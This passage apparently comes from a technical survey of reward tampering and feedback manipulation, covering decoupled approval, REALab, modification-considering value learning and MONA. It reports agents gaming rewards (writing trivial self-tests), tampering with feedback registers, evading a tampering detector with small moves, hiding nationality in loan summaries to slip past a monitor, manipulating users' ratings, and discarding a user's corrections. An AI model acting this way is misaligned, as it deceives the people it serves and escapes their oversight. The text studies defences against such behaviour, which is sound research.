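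The reward function must also be *uninformative*, meaning that reading it teaches the agent nothing useful about the rest of the world. Suppose the user updates the function to give extra reward for diamonds from the left side of the grid, having seen some there. The agent can then learn from the update where to look. Its next action will depend on the new function as a source of information, so the agent has a reason to bring about informative updates, perhaps by pestering the user for them. This incentive to influence the function is milder than an incentive to push it in a particular direction.

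Finally, rewards must be *state-based*, so that the present function scores the state $S_k$ and not the later parameters $\Theta_k$. If the function included a bonus for every step at which rocks are worth 1, the agent would flip the sign for rocks because its present function rewards doing so. A penalty for changed parameters would also break the assumption. It would stop the agent from flipping signs but give it a reason to stop the user from flipping them too.

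### Where the person enters the calculation

Everything so far protects a program. Whether it also protects a person depends on where the designer has put the person in the formula.

In the simplest arrangement, the user's only role is to update the reward function. The agent acts, the user gives feedback, and a learning algorithm turns all the feedback so far into new reward parameters. Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. It assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, then asks which they want. A standard agent gains from this because the answer makes its future rewards easier to earn. A TI-unaware agent gains nothing because the answer affects only later parameters, which don't enter its score.

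In a version of the grid with feedback, the agent can ask an expert or a fool what the user values. The user values diamonds at 1 or −1, and rocks at 1 or −1, with equal probability. The expert reports these values correctly, and the fool always reports 1 for both. Suppose there is one diamond and one rock, and the agent delivers whatever the report says is worth delivering. If it asks the expert, its expected reward is 1, and the user's average benefit is also 1. If it asks the fool, its reward is 2, so a standard agent seeks out the fool even though the user's average benefit is then 0.

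In another version, the expert and the fool chase the agent. A TI-aware agent runs from both, and if one catches it, it then runs only from the other, whose report would change its new goal. A TI-unaware agent wanders until it meets one of them. It usually meets the expert first because the grid's layout makes the expert easier to reach, not because it prefers good advice. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the feedback has to be stable as well as free from deliberate influence. The user must also keep control. Everitt and colleagues warn that a TI-unaware agent might remove the user's ability to give feedback as a side effect of some other plan, so the reward function must already be accurate enough to score such plans badly.

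The result is different if the present reward function measures the person's future approval. Let $x_k$ be the outcome of an errand at step $k$, $H_k$ the user's standards at that step, and $g(x_k, H_k)$ the rating that results. If the reward program just returns the rating, a current-RF agent maximises

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} g(x_k, H_k).$$

The program stays fixed, but the user's standards can change because they are part of the state of the world, which the agent is supposed to influence. Recommending the addictive games still raises the user's rating, and the current reward function gives more reward for a higher rating. Manipulating the user can therefore increase the agent's reward even when all three assumptions hold and nobody has changed the code.

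To protect the standards in the same way as the code, the agent would have to maximise the sum of $g(x_k, H_t)$, which amounts to a fixed baseline for the user's standards. That requires query access to the user, who would have to say today how they would rate outcomes that haven't happened, or a model that answers correctly for them. Everitt and colleagues reject a similar idea for cameras, because the relation between the world and the camera's image is usually complex and outside the designer's control, while the reward function typically runs on a nearby computer. A person's judgement is more like the camera in this respect.

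### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An agent is *wireheading* when it takes control of its own reward. The term is an analogy to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Demski divides wireheading into an easy and a hard problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II*.

The easy problem arises when an agent tries to predict its reward system's output and make it large, because the agent then gains by breaking into the system. The solution is to have the agent use the system to evaluate its plans, as in current-RF optimization. Demski contrasts this with punishing the agent whenever it interferes with its reward. The punishments would have to cover every kind of interference in advance, while the agent keeps getting smarter and the reward system stays the same. Changing what the agent maximises removes the need to anticipate every kind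 of interference.

The hard problem remains when the goal is to satisfy a human, because the system that evaluates plans must then define how much the human likes a plan. Demski observes that such definitions are usually open to manipulation. With $g(x_k, H_k)$, the agent uses its current evaluation function exactly as intended, and that function leads it to manipulate the user's mind.

Another of Demski's arguments suggests that a designer may not be able to keep the person out of the reward function. Suppose a system learns what "building a bridge" means from examples that people have labelled. The hypothesis that it means "whatever people label as building a bridge" will always fit those labels at least as well as the intended meaning. Counterexamples can't rule it out, because people have to label them too. Similarly, a reward function learned from a user's ratings of an assistant may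 come to measure either good errands or whatever gets high ratings, and the designer can't tell which from the training ratings. In the second case, the user is part of the agent's objective, although the designer never chose to put them there.

A reader recognised the easy problem in the 2019 paper, and Everitt proposed in reply that the easy problem is reward function tampering and the hard problem is *feedback tampering*, which means influencing the data that trains the reward function. Demski's division does not cover a third kind, tampering with the reward function's inputs.

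The correspondence helps relate the two vocabularies, but it makes the hard problem look closer to solved than it is. The 2019 paper uses the same device that solves the easy problem to show that a TI-unaware agent has no incentive to tamper with feedback. Demski's hard problem is to make an agent aim at what a person wants. A TI-unaware agent instead aims at its latest estimate of what the person wants and is indifferent to whether that estimate improves. Because it is also indifferent to what the user will say next, it has no incentive to deliberately manipulate the user or to find out what the user really wants. Demski's third category, agents that maximise human approval of each individual action, puts the human back into the loop, but these agents have to rely on a learned model of human evaluation and compete with systems that plan ahead.

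Feedback tampering is also a mixed category. In the 2019 version, it covers a robot that presses the feedback button on its own head by banging its head against a wall, and a city-management system that submits votes in favour of its own decisions. Neither of these changes a person, but the category also covers an agent that gives its user a drug that makes them approve of anything.

The 2019 version lists feedback tampering as its own type, beside reward function tampering and input tampering. The 2021 version keeps only two types and treats feedback as one more way the reward function can change. This simplifies the mathematics, since a hacked program and a misled user both reach the agent through $\Theta$ and a single result covers both. But the difference between them matters when choosing a design. An agent that guards its reward function has some advantage if the threat is a stranger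 altering a program, but if the changes come from the user's feedback, the same agent will try to stop the user from giving any more. The 2019 version therefore calls the choice between TI-aware and TI-unaware agents unclear for programs and much easier for feedback. Both versions also describe agents that learn about the user's real preferences, or about what the user would have said without the agent's influence, and these agents have a reason to keep feedback informative.

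### An agent that checks what it learns

Often the agent cannot query the reward function and has to learn it from the rewards it receives, some of which may come from tampering. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea of judging by present values to this setting. The method works with agents that store their experience and train on it repeatedly. Each stored item, called a *transition*, records a state, an action, the reward, and the next state.

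When a new transition's reward differs from the one the agent's learned reward model predicted, the method makes two copies of the agent. One trains on the old experience plus the new transition, and the other trains for equally long on the old experience alone. The method then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the agent's current reward model and its current estimate of long-run value. The agent discards the transition if the copy that learned from it scores lower, and keeps it otherwise.

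Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores are always within $\epsilon$ of a policy's true value, the check rejects every transition that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's current values, so the agent needs some initial experience without tampering. In the grid worlds, this experience came from versions where the agent couldn't cheat. In the simulated robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the cheat.

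Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in seven environments, with ten runs in each:

| Environment | Intended task | Way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | move a box upwards | a cell that pays 5 but leads the agent to move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | cross it when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | water tomatoes | a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
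| Rocks and Diamonds | deliver diamonds, not rocks | a switch that makes a rock pay 10 |
| Reacher | move a robot arm to a target | hold the arm in a small region for 15 steps to get 50 |
| Ant | walk forwards | hit the ground hard at speed to trigger a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | run forwards | lower the front of the body at speed to trigger a faulty sensor |

The ordinary learning algorithms learned to collect reward without doing the intended task. With the check, agents performed the intended task about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven environments, but training the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only because the researchers gave it a simulator that the bucket didn't affect. In Box Moving, the method behaved like the unprotected algorithm without initial safe training, but 300 steps of that training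 were enough in every run.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, in which they froze the reward model after the initial training and dropped the check. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments, so preventing it from learning new rewards was enough in those five. The evidence for the check was strongest in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with a frozen model did worse than the worst run with the true reward. But even there, the check detected cheating less consistently when the researchers drew ten supervisors on the grid instead of one, a purely visual change.

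None of the tests includes a human judge or a simulated one. The supervisor in Absent Supervisor comes closest, but it is a marker on the grid that is present half the time and determines whether the agent is penalized for crossing the forbidden cell. It has no beliefs or standards for the agent to manipulate. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to leave switches, buttons and faulty sensors alone, but they provide no evidence about manipulating people.

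Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the check allows harmful behaviour if the agent's present values already favour it. Their example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect bonuses instead of following the track. This suggests that if a person's initial ratings of an assistant already rewarded flattery, the check would let the assistant learn to flatter more.

The check could also reject honest feedback. Suppose the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid changes their mind and starts giving −1 for diamonds. The agent predicted 1, so it runs the check. The copy that learns from the new reward avoids diamonds, which the current reward model scores badly, so the agent discards the correction. Like the TI-aware agent, it judges a change of goal by its current goal. It wouldn't go out of its way to avoid the user, because the check affects only what it learns, not how it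 chooses actions. But it could keep discarding the correction each time the user repeats it.

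## Approval for an action other than the one taken

An agent can't run a person's judgement on imagined futures as it can run a reward program, but it can ask the person about actions it won't take. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) bases a training method on this. At each step, the agent takes one action, asks for a rating of another, and learns only from that rating. If the action it takes inflates ratings, the inflated rating goes to whichever action it asked about, not specifically to the one that caused the inflation.

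### Approval-directed agents

The method is a version of the *approval-directed agent*, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014. This agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, which is how good its operator would consider $a$ "upon reflection".

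Such an agent chooses actions by its overseer's approval rather than by their outcomes. In chess, it makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win, so its play is limited by what the overseer can recognise. But Christiano expected its failures to be milder. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent becomes passive, whereas an agent with a wrongly specified goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

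An action can affect its own rating both by being the action the overseer rates and by changing how the overseer rates, for example through hypnosis. Christiano's approval-directed agent considers only the first effect, so it doesn't favour hypnotising the overseer as a way to get top ratings. Suppose action X makes the overseer raise every rating by 0.2, and the overseer always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that receives ratings only for the actions it takes will compare X's inflated rating with Y's ordinary one and prefer X by 0.1. An approval-directed agent compares both actions under the same expectation about the overseer's state, so it prefers Y by 0.1 whether or not the ratings are inflated. To learn to make this comparison from feedback, it needs ratings of actions it didn't take.

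### The corrupt feedback MDP

Uesato and colleagues work in the formal model that Kumar and colleagues developed alongside REALab, the *corrupt feedback MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task. It includes a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much later rewards count. The corrupt feedback MDP adds queries, answers and the corruption function $c$, as in the case of the personal assistant, and puts the events of each step in order:

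1. In state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
2. The person's true feedback on the query is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The world moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$, which depends on $S_t$ and $A_t$.
4. The agent receives $\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$.

The agent never sees the reward $r$, which is used only to evaluate it afterwards. The designer chooses the feedback function $\delta$. For approval feedback, the queries are actions, and $\delta(s, a_1) > \delta(s, a_2)$ whenever the person would rather the agent took $a_1$ than $a_2$ in state $s$. Since the person already considers consequences when approving an action, the designer can set $\gamma$ to 0 and train each action only on the feedback for that step, which is called *myopic optimization*. Uesato and colleagues assume that the person understands the environment well enough that taking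 the most approved action at every step gives the highest total reward.

If corruption can take any form, no method can learn the task. An agent whose feedback always reads "five stars" gets no information from it. Uesato and colleagues therefore restrict their proofs to *additive query-independent corruption*,

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is a fixed amount for each state. A button that adds points to the agent's score is an example. The agent's action can determine whether the score is inflated, but the inflation is the same whatever the agent asks about.

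### Why the corruption cancels

The simpler of their two algorithms modifies *policy gradients*, a family of methods that adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ to make well-rated actions more likely. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$ and separately draws a query $k$ from the same policy. It takes $a$, the world moves to $s'$, and a possibly corrupted rating $\tilde d$ of $k$ arrives. The update is

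$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Ordinary policy-gradient training on approval is the same algorithm with $k = a$.

In an invented example, an assistant can either run an errand, which the user rates 6, or take a second action, which the user rates 3. In one version, the second action is pressing a button that adds 8 to every rating. In the other, it is making an argument that raises the user's rating of making that argument by 5 but doesn't change the errand's rating.

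| Action | Query | Rating received, button | Rating received, argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errand | Errand | 6 | 6 |
| Errand | Second act | 3 | 3 |
| Second act | Errand | 14 | 6 |
| Second act | Second act | 11 | 8 |

An ordinary agent sees only the rows where action and query match. It compares 6 for the errand with 11 for the button and learns to press the button. A decoupled agent sees all four rows. The errand scores 14 and the button 11 when the agent has pressed the button, and they score 6 and 3 when it hasn't. The errand is therefore ahead by 3 however often the agent presses the button.

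The general proof takes the average of the update. With additive query-independent corruption, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the update the agent would get from uncorrupted approval. The second is a product of two separate averages because the corruption depends on the action, and the agent drew the query independently of the action. Its last factor is zero:

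$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so a bonus that every query receives equally cannot raise them all, and on average it changes none of them. When $k = a$, the corruption and the gradient depend on the same draw, so the average of their product no longer splits into a product of averages, and the bonus goes to the action that caused it. Even when the average effect is zero, corruption still moves the policy on individual steps, so large corruption makes learning noisier.

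A designer could get similar protection by having a person rate every proposed action before the agent takes it, since an action can't corrupt a rating already given. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because someone would have to be present at every step. With decoupling, the person can rate queries when it suits them.

### A shared policy can bring the tampering back

The second algorithm adapts Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value. Independent draws were not enough for this algorithm. In a small test, Uesato and colleagues gave an agent two actions. The first had a true approval of 1, and the second had a true approval of 0 but added 10 to any rating received at that step. The expected rating was higher for the first action at every step, but without a further correction the agent usually learned to prefer the second.

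The cause was the agent's changing policy. While the agent favoured the corrupting action, it often took that action and often asked about it, so most ratings of that action came when ratings were inflated. While it favoured the other action, it asked mostly about that one and got ordinary ratings. The query and the action were independent at any moment but correlated over training as a whole. The correction weights each update in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that query. In 100 runs of each version, the agent favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs with the correction, in 15% without it, and in none without decoupling.

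This matters for any designer who pools feedback over time. If users were more generous during the months when an assistant flattered them, the log will contain many generous ratings of flattery and fewer ordinary ones, even if the designer sampled every query at random from the assistant's behaviour at the time.

### Self-aggrandizing actions

The argument in the right-hand column of the table breaks the assumption because it changes only one of the two ratings. Uesato and colleagues call such acts *self-aggrandizing* because the acts raise the feedback on queries about themselves. The researchers describe their assumption as too strong for many real-world settings because such acts exist.

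Decoupling still helps a little. Let $q$ be the probability that the assistant makes the argument at a given step. The average rating of the errand is 6. The average rating of the argument is

$$3(1-q) + 8q = 3 + 5q,$$

which exceeds 6 only if $q$ is above 0.6. An assistant that starts out arguing less often than that will learn to argue less still, and one that starts above it will learn to argue all the time. Without decoupling, the argument earns 8 whenever the assistant makes it, so the assistant learns to argue from any starting point. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could survive in a weaker form if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, and leave the proof to future work.

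Christiano saw a similar loop in approval-directed agents. An agent that expects to take control of its overseer's ratings also expects taking control to be rated highly, so it does, and the expectation comes true. One of his precautions was to keep actions so small that no single one could contain a whole plan for seizing control. But people find small actions hard to rate. A user can say whether the assistant should book the morning flight, but not whether it should move the cursor two pixels to the left. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to use larger actions for this reason, and acknowledge that a single action may then be enough to tamper with the feedback.

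### Apples, blocks and a simulated approver

Uesato and colleagues tested their algorithms in REALab, a set of simulated 3D worlds in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. A *register* is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later reading too.

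In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple that is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The approver was a neural network, rather than a person, and had learned to value actions in a version of the task where rewards reached it directly. For each action queried, it wrote into the register how much better that action was than the average action. It didn't penalise tampering, because the method was meant to work even when the evaluator can't recognise every form of tampering.

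They counted an episode as tampered with if a register's reading ever differed by more than 10 from the number written to it.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
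| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate.

Short-sighted training on approval, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way had no incentive to seek out a register, and tampered only when collecting apples brought it close to one. Decoupling cut tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. Its effect on the number of apples collected was clear for Q-learning, but for policy gradients the gain of 0.3 is within the variation between training runs.

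The detector was a network that recognised tampering in recorded episodes. It penalised the agent for suspicious behaviour and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. It caught every episode in which a standard agent that had never trained against it tampered. An agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

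In two further experiments, the benefit of decoupling depended on the task. In 1,000 randomly generated small problems, where corruption was larger than the rewards, the decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the approver's true return every time, while the version without decoupling did so in 35% of problems. In Seek-Avoid, another REALab task, the approver had learned to disapprove of tampering, and all the approval agents, with or without decoupling, tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning.

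The blocks represent only some of the ways feedback can go wrong. According to Kumar and colleagues, a two-block register can shift all feedback permanently by a constant, or change the reading at the current step, but it can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions. Uesato and colleagues state that REALab doesn't fully satisfy their assumption either, so the method tolerates some violations. But the experiment could not include a lasting self-aggrandizing effect, which a successful argument would have.

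The registers were also easy to avoid. Agents could solve the tasks without noticing that the blocks moved, and in several experiments the researchers had to place the blocks closer to the apples before agents discovered tampering at all. A personal assistant can't avoid its user, because it has to predict the user's thoughts and responses to do its job, and the same predictions would help it influence them. The user is in effect a register that stays within reach throughout a conversation, so if short-sighted agents tamper with registers within reach, a short-sighted assistant may do the same to its user.

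### Later tests

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) later tested a related method. Two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, particularly when summarising text. When the grades no longer counted towards the reward, the inflation shrank, but the models could still be significantly overconfident. This supports the general idea of separating an agent from its evaluation, but Africa and Ting did this by removing the grade from the reward, whereas Uesato and colleagues keep the rating and change which action it is about.

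A more closely related method did worse in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on short-sighted training. The method had a frozen agent finish the task after each of the learner's actions and used the result as approval for that action. In a simulated loan office, the learner had to summarise applications without mentioning nationality, although nationality predicted the correct decision. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen agent's decisions followed the tone. Freezing the agent kept the learner from coordinating with its future self, but the frozen agent still read what the learner wrote, as a human reviewer would. Neither paper tests whether decoupled ratings from real people resist manipulation.

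### A good mood and a good argument

Kumar and colleagues use a displaced block to represent either a falsified rating or a change in the user's preferences. Whether decoupling handles a preference change as well as it handles a falsified rating depends on the kind of change.

A user in a good mood may add a star to every rating. This fits the assumption, and decoupling cancels the effect, at least when the increase doesn't push any rating past the top of the scale. On a five-star scale, a user who would have given 5 and 3 but is inclined to add 2 stars to each will give both a 5, which erases the difference between them.

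An argument can raise a user's ratings of some actions without changing the rest. If an assistant persuades its user that easily automated services matter most, the user will rate those services higher and the others the same as before. Likewise, a taste for addictive games raises the user's rating of game recommendations but not of flight bookings. Many false beliefs also affect only some ratings, such as the belief that a particular airline never charges for baggage.

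The assumption excludes every change of standards that matters to the agent's choice. The agent learns from approval only which actions the person prefers to which others. Adding the same amount to every rating leaves those preferences as they were and changes only how the person reports their judgement. A change in the preferences themselves moves some ratings relative to others, and the proof doesn't cover that. The theorem therefore protects the feedback channel against a common distortion, such as a mood that shifts every rating equally, but it doesn't prevent the agent from learning from a person whose mind the agent has changed.

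The threshold of 0.6 rests on the assumption that an argument affects only ratings given at the step when the assistant makes it, so it is less reassuring if the influence lasts longer. Suppose that each argument sways the user for 20 steps, that the assistant argues at random on 5% of steps, and that it can't tell whether the user is currently swayed. The user is unswayed only if the assistant made no argument in the last 20 steps, and the probability of that is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The user is therefore swayed 64% of the time, the average rating of arguing is $3 + 5 \times 0.64 = 6.2$, and the assistant learns to argue more. If the influence lasted only one step, the average rating of arguing at the same rate would be 3.25.

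*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which first formalized decoupled feedback, describes an agent that can learn about the rewards of other states while in one state. The agent can compare reports from different states to find out which are false. This works if some states are safe and the number of corrupt ones is limited. Without such limits, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. A person who has changed their mind poses a similar problem, because they take the new opinion everywhere and asking again in a different place won't reveal the old one.

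### Whose approval counts as true

Whether the argument corrupted the rating depends on what counts as true approval. For the personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues use the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation as the standard. By that standard, a persuaded user's rating of 8 contains 5 points of corruption. The theorem does not cover this corruption because it is specific to one query.

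Uesato and colleagues define approval more simply, as what the person prefers in the current state, and the state of the world includes the person's mind. On a literal reading, the 8 that the user gives after being persuaded is therefore the true approval for that state. No corruption remains, so the assumption holds and the theorem applies. But the theorem then guarantees only that the agent will learn the action with the highest approval in each state, which is the errand if the user has not heard the argument and more of the argument if the user has been won over.

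Oddly, the model also classifies the same change in the user differently from one step to the next. The true feedback depends on $S_t$, the state before the action, and the corruption depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state after it. If the assistant wins the user over at step $t$, the effect on that step's rating counts as corruption. At step $t+1$, the user's new opinion is part of the starting state, so the same effect counts as true approval.

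Both definitions lead to the same training, because the agent receives an 8 either way. They differ only in whether an observer would call the result a failure. The guarantee fails for persuaded users under the first definition, while under the second it holds but doesn't protect them.

Short-sighted training removes one danger, because an agent that gets no credit for later ratings has no reason to change the user today so that tomorrow's ratings will be higher. If the user rates the argument 3 and the errand 6 before hearing the argument, the agent won't learn to make the argument. But the convenience of rating queries later makes that timing harder to ensure. A user who rates yesterday's queries this evening will use this evening's standards, which the assistant's actions in between may have changed.

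### The agent's own policy as the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues see a policy baseline in decoupled approval. Its default is unusual because it is the agent's current policy, from which the agent samples a second time, rather than a separate policy that the designers trust.

This makes no difference for additive corruption, because any baseline adds the same amount to every query, but it makes a large difference for an argument that changes minds. The average of $3 + 5q$ depends on $q$, the rate at which the assistant argues, so an assistant that has already swayed its user is judged by the swayed user. If a trusted policy that never argued chose all the actions during training, and the learner supplied only the queries, the argument would earn 3 however much the learner favoured it. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend a baseline that doesn't depend on the current policy, because the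 standard proofs that training will converge require it.

A separate policy can leave the agent without ratings for the situations it gets into. Uesato and colleagues draw both actions from the agent's own policy partly to avoid this. A cautious default assistant, for example, might never reach the situations in which a more capable one needs advice. The protection would also end with training, because the learner must eventually act for itself, and any later training on its users' ratings would rely on people it had already influenced.

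Uesato and colleagues note that approval may also be harder to give for an action the agent doesn't take, because the person has to imagine its consequences. For example, a user can see that a flight booking they received is bad, but to judge a booking that was never made, they must rely on their beliefs about the airline, which the assistant may have supplied.

Finally, the model assumes that the next state depends on the action and not on the query, so asking a question doesn't change the person. This is reasonable when the query is about a movement in a room full of apples. But if the assistant's actions are messages, the user has to read a message to rate it, and a persuasive message can persuade the user even if the assistant only asks whether to send it. Queries about the argument would then earn 8 every time, as they do without decoupling, even if the assistant never made the argument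 as an action.

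## Short-sighted training on far-sighted approval

Short-sighted training accounted for most of the drop in tampering in Uesato and colleagues' experiment with apples and blocks. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in January 2025, relies on short-sighted training alone. An overseer, either a person or another AI model, forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. Training then scores each step using only that forecast and the step's immediate reward.

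### Two sources of foresight

At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises the present reward plus the expected later ones:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big].$$

MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

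An ordinary agent can find by chance a strange sequence of actions that earns a high reward at the end, and training will reinforce the whole sequence even if nobody understands why it worked. In a post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-optimization". A MONA agent has only "foresight-via-reward", so it is rewarded for preparatory steps when the overseer can see what they are for.

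In practice, the designer cuts each recorded episode into single steps before the usual policy-gradient update. For an episode with two steps and rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the ordinary update (without discounting) is proportional to

$$(r_1 + r_2)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1) + r_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s_2),$$

and MONA's is proportional to

$$r_1\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1) + r_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s_2).$$

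Suppose an assistant helps a user choose home insurance in two messages, and the user rates each message as it arrives. In the first, the assistant can simply answer a question, or it can also run down a comparison website that the user trusts. In the second, it recommends a policy, either after careful research or carelessly. The attack on the website annoys the user slightly, but a user who no longer checks the website is easily impressed by a confident, careless recommendation. With invented ratings:

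| First message | Second message | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Careful | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Plain answer | Careless | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Attack on the website | Careful | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Attack on the website | Careless | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Ordinary training reinforces the attack because it leads to a total of 14. Under MONA, the model learns to give the plain answer in the first message, because that scores 6 and the attack scores 5. It then learns to do the research for the second message, because that scores 6 and the careless recommendation scores 3. The attack and the careless recommendation increase the reward only in combination, which makes the scheme what Farquhar and colleagues call a *multi-step reward hack*.

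But if the user already distrusts the website, the MONA agent will learn to be careless, since 9 is more than 6. The agent has no incentive to make a user gullible, but it does have an incentive to exploit a user who already is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stumble on the set-up for a hack and then use it, though they consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for one.

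### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both agents got the same feedback at every step, so they differed only in whether later rewards were credited to earlier steps. A commenter on the post asked whether MONA just means rewarding the process instead of the outcome. It involves more than that, because the ordinary agents received the same rewards for good process and still cheated.

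The first setting represents a developer who relies on an agent to help measure the agent's own work. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

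After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent instead called Python's sorting function. Across ten training runs per method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

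The second setting is the loan office, but here the agent makes the decision itself, seeing only its own summary. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA reached roughly that score in five runs, and the ordinary agent scored nearly 1. A monitor that penalised references to nationality on a scale from 0 to 1 gave both agents average penalties below 0.002.

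The ordinary agent had hidden the nationality in its summaries by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with the same figures. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't. In one run they had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. An agent can therefore learn to hide its reasoning without pressure from a monitor.

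The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in gives a reward of 1, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and get a reward of 2. The overseer's forecasts came from a policy that did the task as intended.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures for the neural-network version. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original team's released data, so they confirm the published result but don't independently replicate it. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always cheated, it unlearned the cheating, so its success in the grid didn't depend on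 the agent failing to discover the trick.

They also tried horizons between one step and the whole episode. Longer horizons usually made the agent more competent but also more likely to cheat. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it began to cheat only at longer horizons.

### What the method gives up

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. In the loan office this was intended, because the ordinary agent earned the extra 0.6 by using nationality. But a MONA agent may also give up good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until later in the match. An overseer asked to forecast the move's value would probably have given it a low rating.

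The loss depends on how good the forecasts are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast for each action is the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. The agent can outperform its overseer because judging a proposed step is often easier than thinking of it.

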